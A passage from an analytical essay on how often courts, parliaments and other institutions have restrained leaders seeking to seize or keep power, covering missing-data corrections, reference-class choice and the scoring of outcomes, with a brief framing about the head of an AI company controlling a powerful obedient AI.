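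Their evidence on courts covers both successful and failed attempts to get round presidential term limits. They found only one national court that had halted an attempt. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, after letting him seek a second. Niger's court tried to stop an attempt and failed. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, judges helped the president to stay, for instance by ruling that his first term did not count. Six presidents relied mainly on their courts, and five succeeded. The sixth failed only because a regional court became involved.

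Legal scholars had often cited the Colombian ruling as proof that courts can protect democracy, and the wider count is a useful corrective. But the result depends somewhat on which years the study covers. Argentina's Supreme Court unanimously rejected Menem's bid for a third term in 1999, a year before the study period begins. In February 2024, after the study period, Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled a ten-month postponement of the presidential election, and the country voted in March. Courts may also do better than this record suggests if presidents who face independent judges seldom try to extend their time in office.

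Newer work on Latin America mostly supports the pessimistic view of courts. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes how opponents attacked term limits in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua by arguing that they violate human rights. Term limits gave way in all four cases, so the cases illustrate how judges can help a president but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

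Recent global figures also count only leaders who succeeded. Freedom House (2026) reports that in at least 36 countries the current head of state has altered term limits, or benefited from such a change, to remain in power. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) reports that leaders of 14 African countries have stayed for more than two terms by evading limits, part of a pattern since 2015 that reversed a trend towards compliance. These figures are good evidence that the problem is widespread, and the African report also suggests that it has grown, but neither source gives the share of attempts that failed. *Undermining Democracy*, by Sert, Batista and colleagues, uses data on 428 presidential terms in Africa and Latin America up to 2023 to study how evasion affects later elections.

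### European parliaments before 1789

In *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*, Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2012) counted the years in each century in which each of 32 parliaments met, giving each parliament a score from 0 to 100 per century. This is a simpler measure than success or failure. To count as a parliament, an assembly had to be an independent body with its own rights and include representatives of the towns as well as the clergy and nobles. Its main business had to be granting taxes and taking part in legislation. By this definition, the first parliament met in León, Spain, in 1188.

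The average score rose from 0.3 in the twelfth century to 36 in the sixteenth, then fell to 30 in the seventeenth and 24 in the eighteenth. England, the Netherlands and Sweden went against the trend. Andy Hall uses England after 1688 to show how a parliament can bind a king, but his example comes from the minority of parliaments that grew stronger while most declined.

Someone choosing an example of restraint in 1450 might well have picked Spain, where parliaments had started earliest and were meeting more and more often. Then silver from the Americas gave the Spanish crown an income that the parliament of Castile and its counterparts did not control, and kings had less need to summon them. Denmark's king collected a growing toll from ships passing through the Sound, and in 1660 the country abolished its parliament. French kings introduced a tax around 1439 that did not need the consent of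 the Estates-General, and they eventually stopped summoning the Estates-General. Portugal's parliament met 14 times in the seventeenth century and never in the eighteenth. Van Zanden and colleagues compare the Spanish case to the political effects of oil. Waldner and Smith have since challenged the theory about oil, but the mechanism is plausible here because these parliaments existed mainly to grant taxes.

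Some assemblies fought back. The Dutch revolt of the 1570s, the English conflicts of the 1640s and 1688, and the French Revolution all grew out of quarrels over taxation. Van Zanden and colleagues write that "these famous revolts were successful, but many similar attempts failed," and they name the estates of Bohemia in 1618 and the Catalan parliament in 1640 among the failures. They don't count the failures, so they give no success rate for open revolt.

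The score is also a rough guide to restraint, because kings called parliaments when they needed something. Between 1307 and 1508, English kings always summoned one in the first year of a reign, when they were least secure, but from the fifteenth year on they went without one about half the time. Henry VIII had Parliament meeting all year from 1529 to 1536 because he wanted its help with the Reformation, and it gave him most of what he asked for. The score can also understate restraint. Poland's declined after 1500, even though its nobles gained the right to elect their kings that century. From 1573 the king had to summon parliament only every two years, so a very powerful assembly could score about 50.

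Van Zanden and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure a parliament's effect on decisions, but they seem to have become more confident about the middle of the scale. In a 2010 working paper with the same title, van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker gave Sweden, whose parliament met about once every three years, as a case that the score might not capture well. The published article gives Sweden as an example of how well the score captures intermediate cases.

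The 32 parliaments are also not independent of one another. Five were in Spain and had the same king from the sixteenth century, so one shipment of silver to him could lower all five scores. Still, the broad decline is unlikely to be an artefact of the measure. By the eighteenth century, several parliaments that had once been active no longer met at all, so they couldn't refuse a tax.

### People who are not on the lists

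These counts include only people who governed a state or were trying to keep governing one. The modern lists record actions that only such people can take, such as dissolving a legislature or staying in office past the end of a term. Even if the lists went back far enough, they would omit the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. They would also omit an industrialist who bought a newspaper or bribed senators.

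This gap is serious because the first principal of a very powerful obedient AI might be the head of a company. A founder who controls a majority of the voting shares has no term limit to evade and can dismiss the board without breaking the law. The best-known case of restraint in business is probably the US Supreme Court's 1911 decision to break up Standard Oil, which is famous because the government won. To estimate how often restraint of private power succeeds, researchers would need a list of the companies that governments tried to restrain, including those that outlasted the attempt. Even then, the head of an AI company would differ from an oil magnate in ways the list could not capture.

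## How far could missing cases change the count?

The estimate that restraint works in roughly a fifth to a third of modern cases covers only the cases researchers found. If successes and failures were equally likely to be missed, including the missing cases would not change the estimate.

Let a be the chance that researchers find a record of a success, and b the chance that they find a record of a failure. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and

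**true odds = observed odds × b / a**

Suppose restraint succeeds in 20 of 100 confrontations, and historians find 90 percent of the successes (a = 0.9) but only 30 percent of the failures (b = 0.3). They will find 18 successes and 24 failures, so restraint will appear to work 43 percent of the time. The formula corrects this by multiplying the observed odds, 18/24 or 0.75, by 0.3/0.9. The result is 0.25, or one success for every four failures, which is a success rate of 20 percent.

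Only the ratio of b to a matters. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.1, historians would find 6 successes and 8 failures, and the apparent rate would again be 43 percent.

Nobody can measure a and b directly, because that would require knowing about the cases that left no record. But a researcher can ask how uneven the losses would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

### Testing the self-coup figure

Chin and Wright recorded 46 self-coups by elected leaders, of which at most nine failed. If nine failed, institutions and other opponents stopped about 20 percent of them. The formula gives the true share if researchers were more likely to find failed self-coups than successful ones, or the reverse.

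| Chance of finding a stopped self-coup, compared with a successful one | True share stopped |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as high | 33% |
| A quarter as high | 49% |

Even if Chin and Wright missed no successful self-coups, they would have to have missed 28 stopped ones for the true share to reach half, with 37 of each. That is about three missed for each stopped one they found.

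The count seems unlikely to miss many of the events it was meant to cover. People notice when an elected president sends troops to parliament, and failing at it usually ends a career. Chin and Wright reported in Asia Times that Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic was the only leader in their data who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, and he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand. But survival could also look rare because some failures go unrecorded. If a leader tries something illegal, fails and keeps governing among colleagues who would rather not discuss it, researchers may never learn of the attempt. The failures they know about would then mostly be the ones that brought a leader down.

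Many more stopped attempts could be missing because Chin and Wright's list leaves out conspiracies. The Cline Center records 281 conspiracies and 880 coups that went further. If known conspiracies were equally common relative to self-coups, there would be about 15, and counting them all as stopped would raise the share of attempts that were stopped to 39 percent. This is a rough guess, since a president plotting with his own ministers may be easier or harder to detect than a colonel plotting with other officers.

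Unrecorded successes would instead lower the share of self-coups that were stopped. Adding 14 successes and no failures would reduce it to 15 percent. For the share to reach half, researchers would need to have missed 28 stopped attempts, plus one more for each success they missed. Some successes may be hidden among power grabs that looked legal, since a president who secretly threatens judges into a favourable ruling will appear to have obeyed the law.

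### Reporting a range

Economists face a similar problem when people refuse to answer surveys. One response is to assume that those people resemble the ones who answered. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the exact figures that come from assumptions like this as "incredible certitude". He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". The term fits the disagreement between an optimist who assumes that history is full of unrecorded successes and a pessimist who assumes the unrecorded cases are mostly failures.

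Manski's alternative is to report every value that the data allow. Researchers first count all the missing cases as failures, then count them all as successes, and report both results. If 14 self-coups were missing from the list of 46, the share stopped would lie between 15 percent (9 of 60) and 38 percent (23 of 60). The range is 23 percentage points wide because 23 percent of the cases (14 of 60) are missing. If as many were missing as Chin and Wright found, the range would run from 10 to 60 percent.

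A wider search of the same kind won't narrow the range. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper on whether AI could overcome missing-data problems, Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out that more respondents do not help if the response rate stays the same. American election polls often have response rates below 2 percent. Without assumptions about the people who don't respond, the range for a candidate's support would span at least 98 percentage points, however many people the pollster called.

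Narrowing the range requires a different kind of data or an assumption. Dominitz and Manski favour weak assumptions, such as a limit on how much people who did not answer a survey may differ from those who did. In the example with half the self-coups missing, a researcher might assume that the share stopped among the missing cases is within 20 percentage points of the share among the known ones. This narrows the range from 10–60 percent to 10–30 percent. The 20-point limit is also a guess, but readers can see it and substitute their own. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

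Even if half of all self-coups are missing from the count, a range from 10 to 60 percent rules out the claim that opponents stop elected leaders three times out of four. Such a wide range still sounds like an admission of ignorance, and Manski acknowledges that many scientists dislike answers in this form.

However, the method requires knowing how many cases are missing. Historians of self-coups have no record of missing cases comparable to a pollster's record of people who did not answer the phone.

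### Estimating the number missing from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers can use two lists of events in the same way. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events and m events appear on both, the estimated total is

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Suppose one team finds 40 stopped power grabs and another team, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's cases. If it also found two-thirds of all stopped power grabs, there were 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50 different cases, so about ten are missing from both.

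The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. If the second team checks the first list and adds the 20 events it had missed, it will have 50 events, 40 of them shared, and the formula will give 40 × 50 / 40 = 50. The lists will then seem complete, although the same ten events are still missing. If the teams concentrate on different regions instead, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

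Shared blind spots are worse because comparing the lists won't reveal them. If another 30 power grabs had been stopped in closed countries, where neither team could have found them, the formula would still give 60, but the true total would be 90.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) shows how much an estimate can change when being on one list makes a death more likely to be on the other. The US government had used two official lists to estimate how many people the police killed in 2003–2009 and 2011. One contained 3,620 deaths, the other 3,385, and 1,681 were on both. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives about 7,290. The government made separate estimates for subgroups and got 7,427. But in 26 states, officials compiling one of the lists found cases solely through the media, and a death that attracts reporters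 is probably more likely to reach the other list too. If so, these estimates are too low. To adjust for this, Lum and Ball used estimates of the dependence between similar lists in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had at least three lists. The total rose to about 10,000, with roughly half of the deaths on neither list. Most of those countries were at war, so they may not be a good guide to American policing, although Lum and Ball found that the dependence varied surprisingly little from country to country.

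With three or more lists, researchers can estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other instead of borrowing a figure. But they still have to make an assumption about the events that appear on no list. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) warns that models which fit the recorded data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It advises researchers who can't find a suitable assumption to give no estimate.

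Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, started from 1,562 deadly incidents that the International Organization for Migration recorded between 2014 and 2025. They sorted the sources for each incident into four types (international organisations, governments, charities and the media) and treated each type as a list. Their model allows for newspapers repeating official statements. They estimated that the records include 60 to 71 percent of deadly incidents but 66 to 85 percent of deaths, because incidents with few deaths were the most likely to go unrecorded. A plot that ends with three arrests may also be easy to miss. They had to assume that the organisation's staff noted every type of source that reported an incident. If the staff sometimes stopped after finding one good source, the lists would seem to overlap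 less than they did, and the estimated total number of incidents would tend to be too high.

### Coup lists and their common ancestors

The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* notes that Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan have proposed the same technique for political events in general. Coups look like a promising subject because several teams have listed them and the lists are certainly incomplete. The Cline Center added 94 events to its dataset in January 2025 and 67 more in February 2026, enlarging it by about 16 percent in total. Chansirik's *Documenting Coups D’état That Occurred After World War II* describes an earlier version with 943 coups up to 2019, compared with 1,161 now. Some of the growth comes from recent coups, but much of it comes from older events that the researchers had missed or left out.

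Most of the additions came from other people's lists. The latest revision took 47 events from Colpus, and 66 of the earlier 94 additions were events that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne had considered and discarded. Since Powell and Thyne already knew about those 66 events, their addition is better evidence of disagreement about what a coup is than of failures in the record.

The lists also draw on one another. The Cline Center built its first version partly from a list by the Center for Systemic Peace, and later added events from Powell and Thyne's. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015), its researchers had checked their list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases. Applying the formula to the current versions would therefore make the record look more complete than it is. Differences in definition would make it look less complete.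 Powell and Thyne (2011) compared earlier lists and found that some counted only coups by the armed forces while others also included those by civilians or mercenaries, so one team may have left out an event that it knew about and another team counted.

A researcher could reduce the first problem by using versions of the lists from before the teams compared notes, and the second by applying one definition to every list. The Cline Center's rule that each event needs at least two sources is another obstacle. The rule is a sensible protection against rumours, but it excludes events that only one source reported, and this kind of estimate depends on those events.

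### Short-lived states

Some researchers have tried to model the loss of records instead of counting what is lost. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied how long premodern states lasted, using Seshat, a large databank on past societies, and the Moros dataset. If a state's risk of ending were the same every year, short lifespans would be the most common and longer ones steadily rarer. In the data, though, lifespans of around 200 years were the most common. They concluded that young states are resilient and that the risk of ending rises for about two centuries, then levels off.

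In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Cliodynamics, 2024), Wand asked whether young states seem resilient only because those that collapsed early left too little evidence. Historians may also classify a brief state as an uprising or an interlude, as some do with the English Commonwealth, the eleven years after the execution of Charles I. Seshat's researchers mostly sampled every 100 years, so they could have missed a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

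Wand's model assumes that the risk of ending is constant and that the chance of a state entering the data grows with the time it lasted. The number of recorded states that lasted t years is then proportional to

**e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−μt))**

Here λ is the yearly risk of ending, and μ sets how quickly a state's chance of being in the data grows with time. If μ were 0.01, that chance would be about 10 percent for a state that lasted 10 years and about 86 percent for one that lasted 200. The first factor falls with time and the second rises, so their product peaks in the middle, as the data do.

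The two explanations fit the data almost equally well. On AIC, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, the original model beat Wand's by about 1.1 points on the Moros data, which is negligible, and by slightly more on Seshat. Wand did not calculate a corrected rise in risk. Risk in Wand's model is constant from the start, so the data are compatible with both the rise originally found and no rise at all.

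The second factor is the study's prior, the researcher's existing belief about the record. Longer-lived states plausibly leave more traces, but Wand chose this curve for its simplicity and says that others might fit the data better. Dominitz and Manski object to priors about missing data when there is little basis for choosing one, and their objection applies here if anyone treats Wand's model as the right answer. Wand offers it only as an illustration of what survivorship bias could do, and it works well for that purpose. Similarly, if parliaments that a king dissolved within a year or two left few traces, a study of how long parliaments lasted could make new ones look sturdier than they were.

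### Listing offices instead of incidents

The strongest remedy is to start from a sampling frame, as Versteeg and colleagues did with 234 expiry dates of presidential terms. Researchers then have to record what happened at every date, including events that a list of known incidents would miss. If they could not find out whether the president stayed in office in ten of the 234 cases, the share who stayed would be uncertain by only about four percentage points.

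A list of terms also shows where any hidden attempts must be. Opponents stopped 20 of the 60 known attempts to evade a limit, so another 20 stopped attempts would be needed to raise the share from a third to half. Judging by the proportions in the data, roughly 120 presidents left on time without any visible attempt to stay, so about one in six of them would have to have made an attempt that failed unnoticed. Researchers could choose 30 of the 120 at random, interview former ministers, read cabinet papers and ask foreign embassies what they had heard. If 20 of the 120 had made such an attempt and a thorough search always uncovered it, the chance of finding none among the 30 would be well below 1 percent. This search would provide the different kind of data that Dominitz and Manski call for, and it would take much less work than investigating every president. Researchers could not do the same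 with a list of incidents, because they cannot draw a random sample of events that are not on it.

But even a complete list of terms would not show which presidents were deterred from staying in office and which were happy to retire. Interviews can show this only if a president confided in someone who is willing to talk.

The list itself may also have gaps. Versteeg and colleagues start in 2000, so a ruler who abolished his country's term limit in the 1990s does not appear if nobody restored it. For earlier centuries a historian might list reigns instead of terms, which works reasonably well for England or France but depends on who kept the list. In the thirteenth century BC, the pharaoh Seti I had the names of his predecessors carved on a temple wall at Abydos. The list omits Hatshepsut, a woman who had ruled as king, and Akhenaten, who had closed the temples of the old gods. Egyptologists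 know about both from other monuments, but anyone who used Seti's list as a complete record would miss rulers whom their successors had chosen to leave out.

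## Which past cases are comparable?

A writer with a complete list of past confrontations would still have to decide which of them resemble the one he is worried about, and that choice can change the base rate completely. The Victorian logician John Venn noticed that every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, wondering whether to move to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but Smith would stay in England if he relied on the first and move if he relied on the second.

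Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be English people with tuberculosis. That works if enough of them have gone to Madeira. But each further detail, such as Smith's age or the state of his lungs, leaves fewer people in the class, and the rule sets no minimum number.

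Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem arises in some form under every leading account of probability, although some philosophers had thought it affected only the definition of probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which statistics should shape the belief. Hájek's answer was to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. Smith's chance of benefiting given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are then different quantities that don't contradict each other. Smith still has to choose which one to use in deciding whether to board the ship.

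*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that people who make many predictions at once can use statistical tools to keep the reference class problem small across all of them, but that these tools cannot settle an individual case. The tools are therefore good enough for an insurance company with a million customers, but less useful to a country that has to make a judgment about a single president.

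### One set of presidents, nine base rates

The term-limit study by Versteeg and colleagues shows how much the choice of class of cases can matter. It started from the dates when presidents' terms expired. Every figure below comes from the study's data or from simple arithmetic on it.

| Presidents who | Share for whom the limit held |
|---|---|
| Reached the end of a term | 78% |
| Reached the end of a term, outside the strongest democracies | about 67% |
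| Tried to stay, by any method | 33% |
| Tried to amend the constitution | 38% |
| Asked for one more term | 73% |
| Asked to abolish the limit | 0% |
| Wrote a new constitution | 0% |
| Relied mainly on the courts | 17% |
| Installed a successor they hoped to control | 67% |

The first row gives the share of presidents who left on time, seven in nine. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried to stay. If two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, as in the full data, about a third of all presidents in these countries stayed in office and the limit held for the rest. The last two rows are based on very few presidents.

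The 78 percent figure applies when someone, such as a voter or a foreign investor, knows only that a president's term is ending. The 33 percent figure applies when the president has already made his move and people want to know their chances of stopping him. An optimist who cites the first figure for a president who is already rewriting the constitution is using the wrong reference class, and so is a pessimist who says that restraint fails 67 percent of the time when the president has done nothing yet.

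Neither figure measures how much good a term limit does, because nobody knows how many presidents would have stayed without one.

The right class can also change from week to week. Before Horacio Cartes of Paraguay showed his hand in 2017, a forecaster with these data might have put the chance that he would overstay at somewhere between 22 and 33 percent. Once he backed an amendment, the figure would have jumped to about 63 percent. But he was asking for only one more term, and only 27 percent of such proposals succeeded. Reichenbach's rule favours the last figure, since that class is the narrowest, although it contains just 15 proposals. (Cartes failed, which doesn't show that 27 percent was the right number. One outcome is compatible with any of them.)

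Narrow classes can also lead to conflicting predictions. If a president wants just one more term but asks the judges for it instead of the legislature, the row for modest requests suggests he will fail, while the row for courts suggests he will succeed. Only six presidents relied mainly on their courts, so a class of those who also made modest requests would be too small to show which prediction is better.

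### More powerful by what measure?

People who worry about obedient AI often care most about actors who are more powerful than the institutions facing them. Millidge's claim that restraint very rarely works against unassailable power is about an extreme case of this imbalance. That claim, like any other about such actors, is true by definition if a writer judges power by who won.

An invented set of 100 attempted power grabs, of which institutions stopped 30, shows how much the measure matters.

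| Researcher judges power by | Stopped, where the leader was more powerful | Stopped, where the institution was more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Who won | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
| Who commanded the army a year earlier | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The first row would contain zeros and maximum values whatever had happened, but the second is a finding because it could have come out differently. If institutions had stopped 15 leaders in each group, command of the army would have made no difference.

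A measure of a ruler's power taken beforehand probably needs several parts. One is money, especially income the ruler can collect without anyone's consent, such as the Spanish crown's silver. Another is armed force, including whether anybody else commands troops. A third is information, because a ruler whose police report only to him can act before his opponents know what he is planning. The last is how many people would have to cooperate with a power grab and how easily the ruler could replace those who refused.

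A powerful actor's dependence on others is easy to overlook because a count of soldiers doesn't show it. In the autumn of 1688 James II had a larger army than William of Orange, but he depended on his officers' willingness to fight for him. John Churchill and other officers then went over to William, and James fled without fighting a major battle.

Hindsight can also bias estimates of a ruler's power. A historian who rates James's power today knows that Churchill deserted him. Budgets, muster rolls and ambassadors' reports from earlier in the reign are safer sources because their writers could not have known how it would end.

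Measuring each side's power before the outcome still leaves room for argument about which was stronger. In February 2010, a Colombian court blocked a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run again. A month earlier, an observer could have called Uribe much the stronger side. He was very popular, Congress had approved the referendum, and he commanded an army that had been winning a long war against guerrillas, while the court had no soldiers. On this view, the court restrained a far more powerful actor, and the case counts against pessimism about restraining such actors.

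The same observer could have called the court stronger. The referendum could not legally go ahead without its approval, and the election was only a few months away, so Uribe had little time to find another route. His allies could also manage without him, because Juan Manuel Santos, his former defence minister, was ready to run if Uribe could not, and went on to win. On this view, the court stopped a president who needed its approval, which is unsurprising and is weak evidence about anyone with unassailable power.

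Both descriptions use facts that people knew in January 2010, so neither is circular. But a writer who picks one of them after hearing about the ruling can still make the case support either side. Applying one measure to every case prevents this. If the measure is command of the army, then both Uribe and Boris Yeltsin were more powerful than their constitutional courts, and the researcher has to record a success in Colombia and a failure in Russia.

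### Which failures belong in the class

A study of restraint needs failures as well as successes, but not every case without restraint is a useful failure. This problem is extreme in the study of revolutions, because almost no country has one in any given year, and few scholars would test a theory of revolution on the United States in 1900. The philosopher Carl Hempel found a similar puzzle in logic. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to support the claim about ravens, though few people would check that claim by looking at shoes.

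In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) argue that researchers should choose negative cases, meaning those where the outcome did not occur, only from cases where it was possible. A case qualifies if at least one of the causes in the theory was present, unless some other condition made the outcome impossible.

A study of whether leaders were stopped from seizing or keeping power should include only leaders who tried. Nelson Mandela's retirement after one term is therefore neither a success nor a failure. A ruler who closed a parliament belongs in the study if the parliament had some means of resisting, such as control over taxes or allies in the army. Leaders like Rawlings, who held back because they might fail, are harder to place. They belong in a study of whether institutions keep power in check, but not in one about what happens after an attempt begins.

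The exclusion rule is risky when the researcher already knows the result. Someone might leave out Stalin's purges of 1937 because, by then, probably no Soviet institution could have stopped him. But in May 1924 the party's Central Committee considered Lenin's written advice to remove Stalin as general secretary, and kept him in the job. If the case starts there, it belongs in the study as a major failure of restraint. Researchers should therefore judge whether restraint was possible from the first moment when somebody could have acted.

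Leaving out hopeless cases also changes the question. Suppose institutions stopped 25 of 100 attempts, and a researcher judges that they never had a chance in 35 of the other 75. Excluding those 35 raises the success rate from 25 to 38 percent (25 of 65), which is a reasonable estimate of how often restraint works where it has a chance. Mahoney and Goertz wanted to help researchers test explanations, and hopeless cases may add little to such tests. But people who argue from past restraint need to keep these cases unless they can show that the new case is not hopeless too, which is usually what is in dispute. There is also no sharp line between impossible and very unlikely outcomes.

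### Forecasting from a reference class

Some people think that forecasters should rely on reference classes much more than they do. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells the best-known story in their favour, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members privately estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

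Kahneman called the first kind of estimate, which starts from the details of the project, the inside view. The outside view ignores those details and asks what happened to similar projects. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how their results were distributed.
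3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The expert's figures came from memory, and in McKinsey Quarterly's account Kahneman concedes that this informal survey was not up to scientific standards. An expert might well forget teams that broke up early, in which case the true failure rate was higher than 40 percent.

Construction has better records. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how the British government used past overruns to correct the budgets of transport schemes. A planner who would accept an even chance of going over budget had to add 15 percent to the estimate for a road but 40 percent for a railway. The budget for a busway along an old railway line would therefore depend on whether planners judged it more like a road or a railway.

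Flyvbjerg admits that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technology. But he, Budzier and their colleagues think people are far too quick to call their own case unprecedented. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, they asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, on a ten-point scale, how far they agreed that their project was unique. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun five percentage points larger. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 with the highest scores, and found one for each in the same organisation or the same industry.

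This is good evidence about managers of IT projects but weaker evidence that nothing is ever unprecedented, since banks install compliance software all the time and a database of similar projects was available. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues in the same research group, compares 23 types of project and concludes that IT carries a cost risk unlike that of any other type. A forecaster who put an IT project in the class of "large projects" would therefore have underestimated the risk.

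### Reference class tennis

People who try to forecast AI have debated this method especially vigorously. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one contributor suggested a class for events that seem to have none. Researchers could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and see how many came true. Another contributor replied that if the class isn't immediately obvious, "you can't make one up".

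Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called disputes over which past cases are comparable "reference class tennis". His example was AI that improves itself. One commenter had classed the idea with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and projected an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence, and would predict a much more drastic break with the past. Each class led to a different forecast, and forecasting from past cases gave them no way to decide which class to use.

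Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for students who predict when they will finish an essay, because their past essays resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. He denied that farming and self-improving AI are similar in this way. Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection, and that people should compare how well different abstractions have worked in the past.

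Kokotajlo's (2021) complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* was narrower. He likes reference classes, but he had noticed people also using "outside view" for deference to experts, trend extrapolation and even a feeling that something sounds too weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, so in the other cases people were benefiting from the good reputation of reference classes without using one. He also distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. One reviewer of the post thought people could keep the phrase and ask each other what they meant by it.

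By that distinction, most historical arguments about restraint are analogies. Andy Hall's examples of Rome, England, the United States and Prussia come from different centuries and differ in almost every other way. The expiry dates in the term-limit study are a proper reference class for the next president who reaches his limit, but at best an analogy for the head of an AI company.

An analogy may still suggest a mechanism worth looking for, but writers who call it a base rate claim more precision than they have. This applies equally to pessimists who cite Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

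### Three ways to choose more fairly

One protection against reference class tennis is to fix the criteria before looking at the results. A researcher might decide to include every elected leader since 1950 who moved to extend his own term, and accept whatever result follows. This works less well for history than for experiments, because most people who study restraint already know how the famous cases ended and can write criteria that fit them, even without meaning to. To reduce this problem, a colleague could apply the criteria to case descriptions with the endings removed, or the researcher could test them on future confrontations. Even criteria fixed in advance can select an irrelevant class of cases.

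Another option is to report several classes, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice. Opponents stopped roughly a fifth to a third of attempts, depending on whether a researcher uses Chin and Wright's list, Zhu's list or the term-limit study. These figures are all well under half, so the claim that restraint usually fails once a leader has begun an attempt holds for all three sources. It does not hold for presidents who ask for only one more term, since most of them fail. Averaging the figures would be a mistake, because some leaders appear in more than one class. A writer can still mislead readers by leaving out a class that does not fit the writer's argument.

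*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) treats the choice of class more formally, as a trade-off. If the class contains only companies extraordinarily similar to the one in question, it may be too small to be informative. A researcher can soften that trade-off by keeping a broad class and giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one in whatever causes the outcome. If y is 1 for a case where restraint succeeded and 0 for one where it failed, and w is the weight of each case, then

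**estimated rate = sum of (w × y) / sum of w**

Suppose ten past rulers needed their subjects' taxes, and institutions stopped six of them. Ten others had oil or silver, and institutions stopped one. If all the cases count equally, institutions stopped 7 of 20 rulers, or 35 percent. If the new ruler has oil, a researcher might give the oil and silver cases a weight of 1 and the others 0.2. The estimate is then (1 + 6 × 0.2) / (10 + 10 × 0.2), or about 18 percent.

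The result is only as reliable as the theory behind the weights. A reader persuaded by Waldner and Smith that oil makes little difference might weight all 20 cases equally and get 35 percent again. Weights are also easier to adjust quietly than a list of criteria, so a researcher should publish the unweighted figure next to the weighted one.

Weighting makes the most sense when there are strong reasons to think that a cause matters, and it can't help if no past case resembles the new one. Forecasters then sometimes use a reference class of a different kind and acknowledge that they have done so. There is no record of past fusion power plants, so *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) bases its allowances for cost overruns on other very large projects, while acknowledging that the pattern may not carry over.

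In 2004 a Swedish official found a more careful way to use data from a different kind of case. He had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear plants, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on that. He proposed using their figures for roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, because he assumed nuclear work would be riskier, and raising the estimate as Sweden learned more. This was sensible because he had a good reason to expect the error to run in one direction. Someone who uses the record of presidents to judge a company founder would need a similar reason, but the direction is harder to guess because a founder has no army and usually no term limit.

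## When does a case count as successful restraint?

The weighted estimate in the last section scored each past case 1 if restraint succeeded and 0 if it failed, but many cases are hard to score. In December 2022 President Pedro Castillo of Peru tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree, and Congress removed him within hours. But Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, point out that Congress then concentrated power in its own hands. It co-opted the Constitutional Court and the ombudsman's office, and shielded its members from accountability. A researcher scoring the case that night would have recorded a success, but might not have done so two years later.

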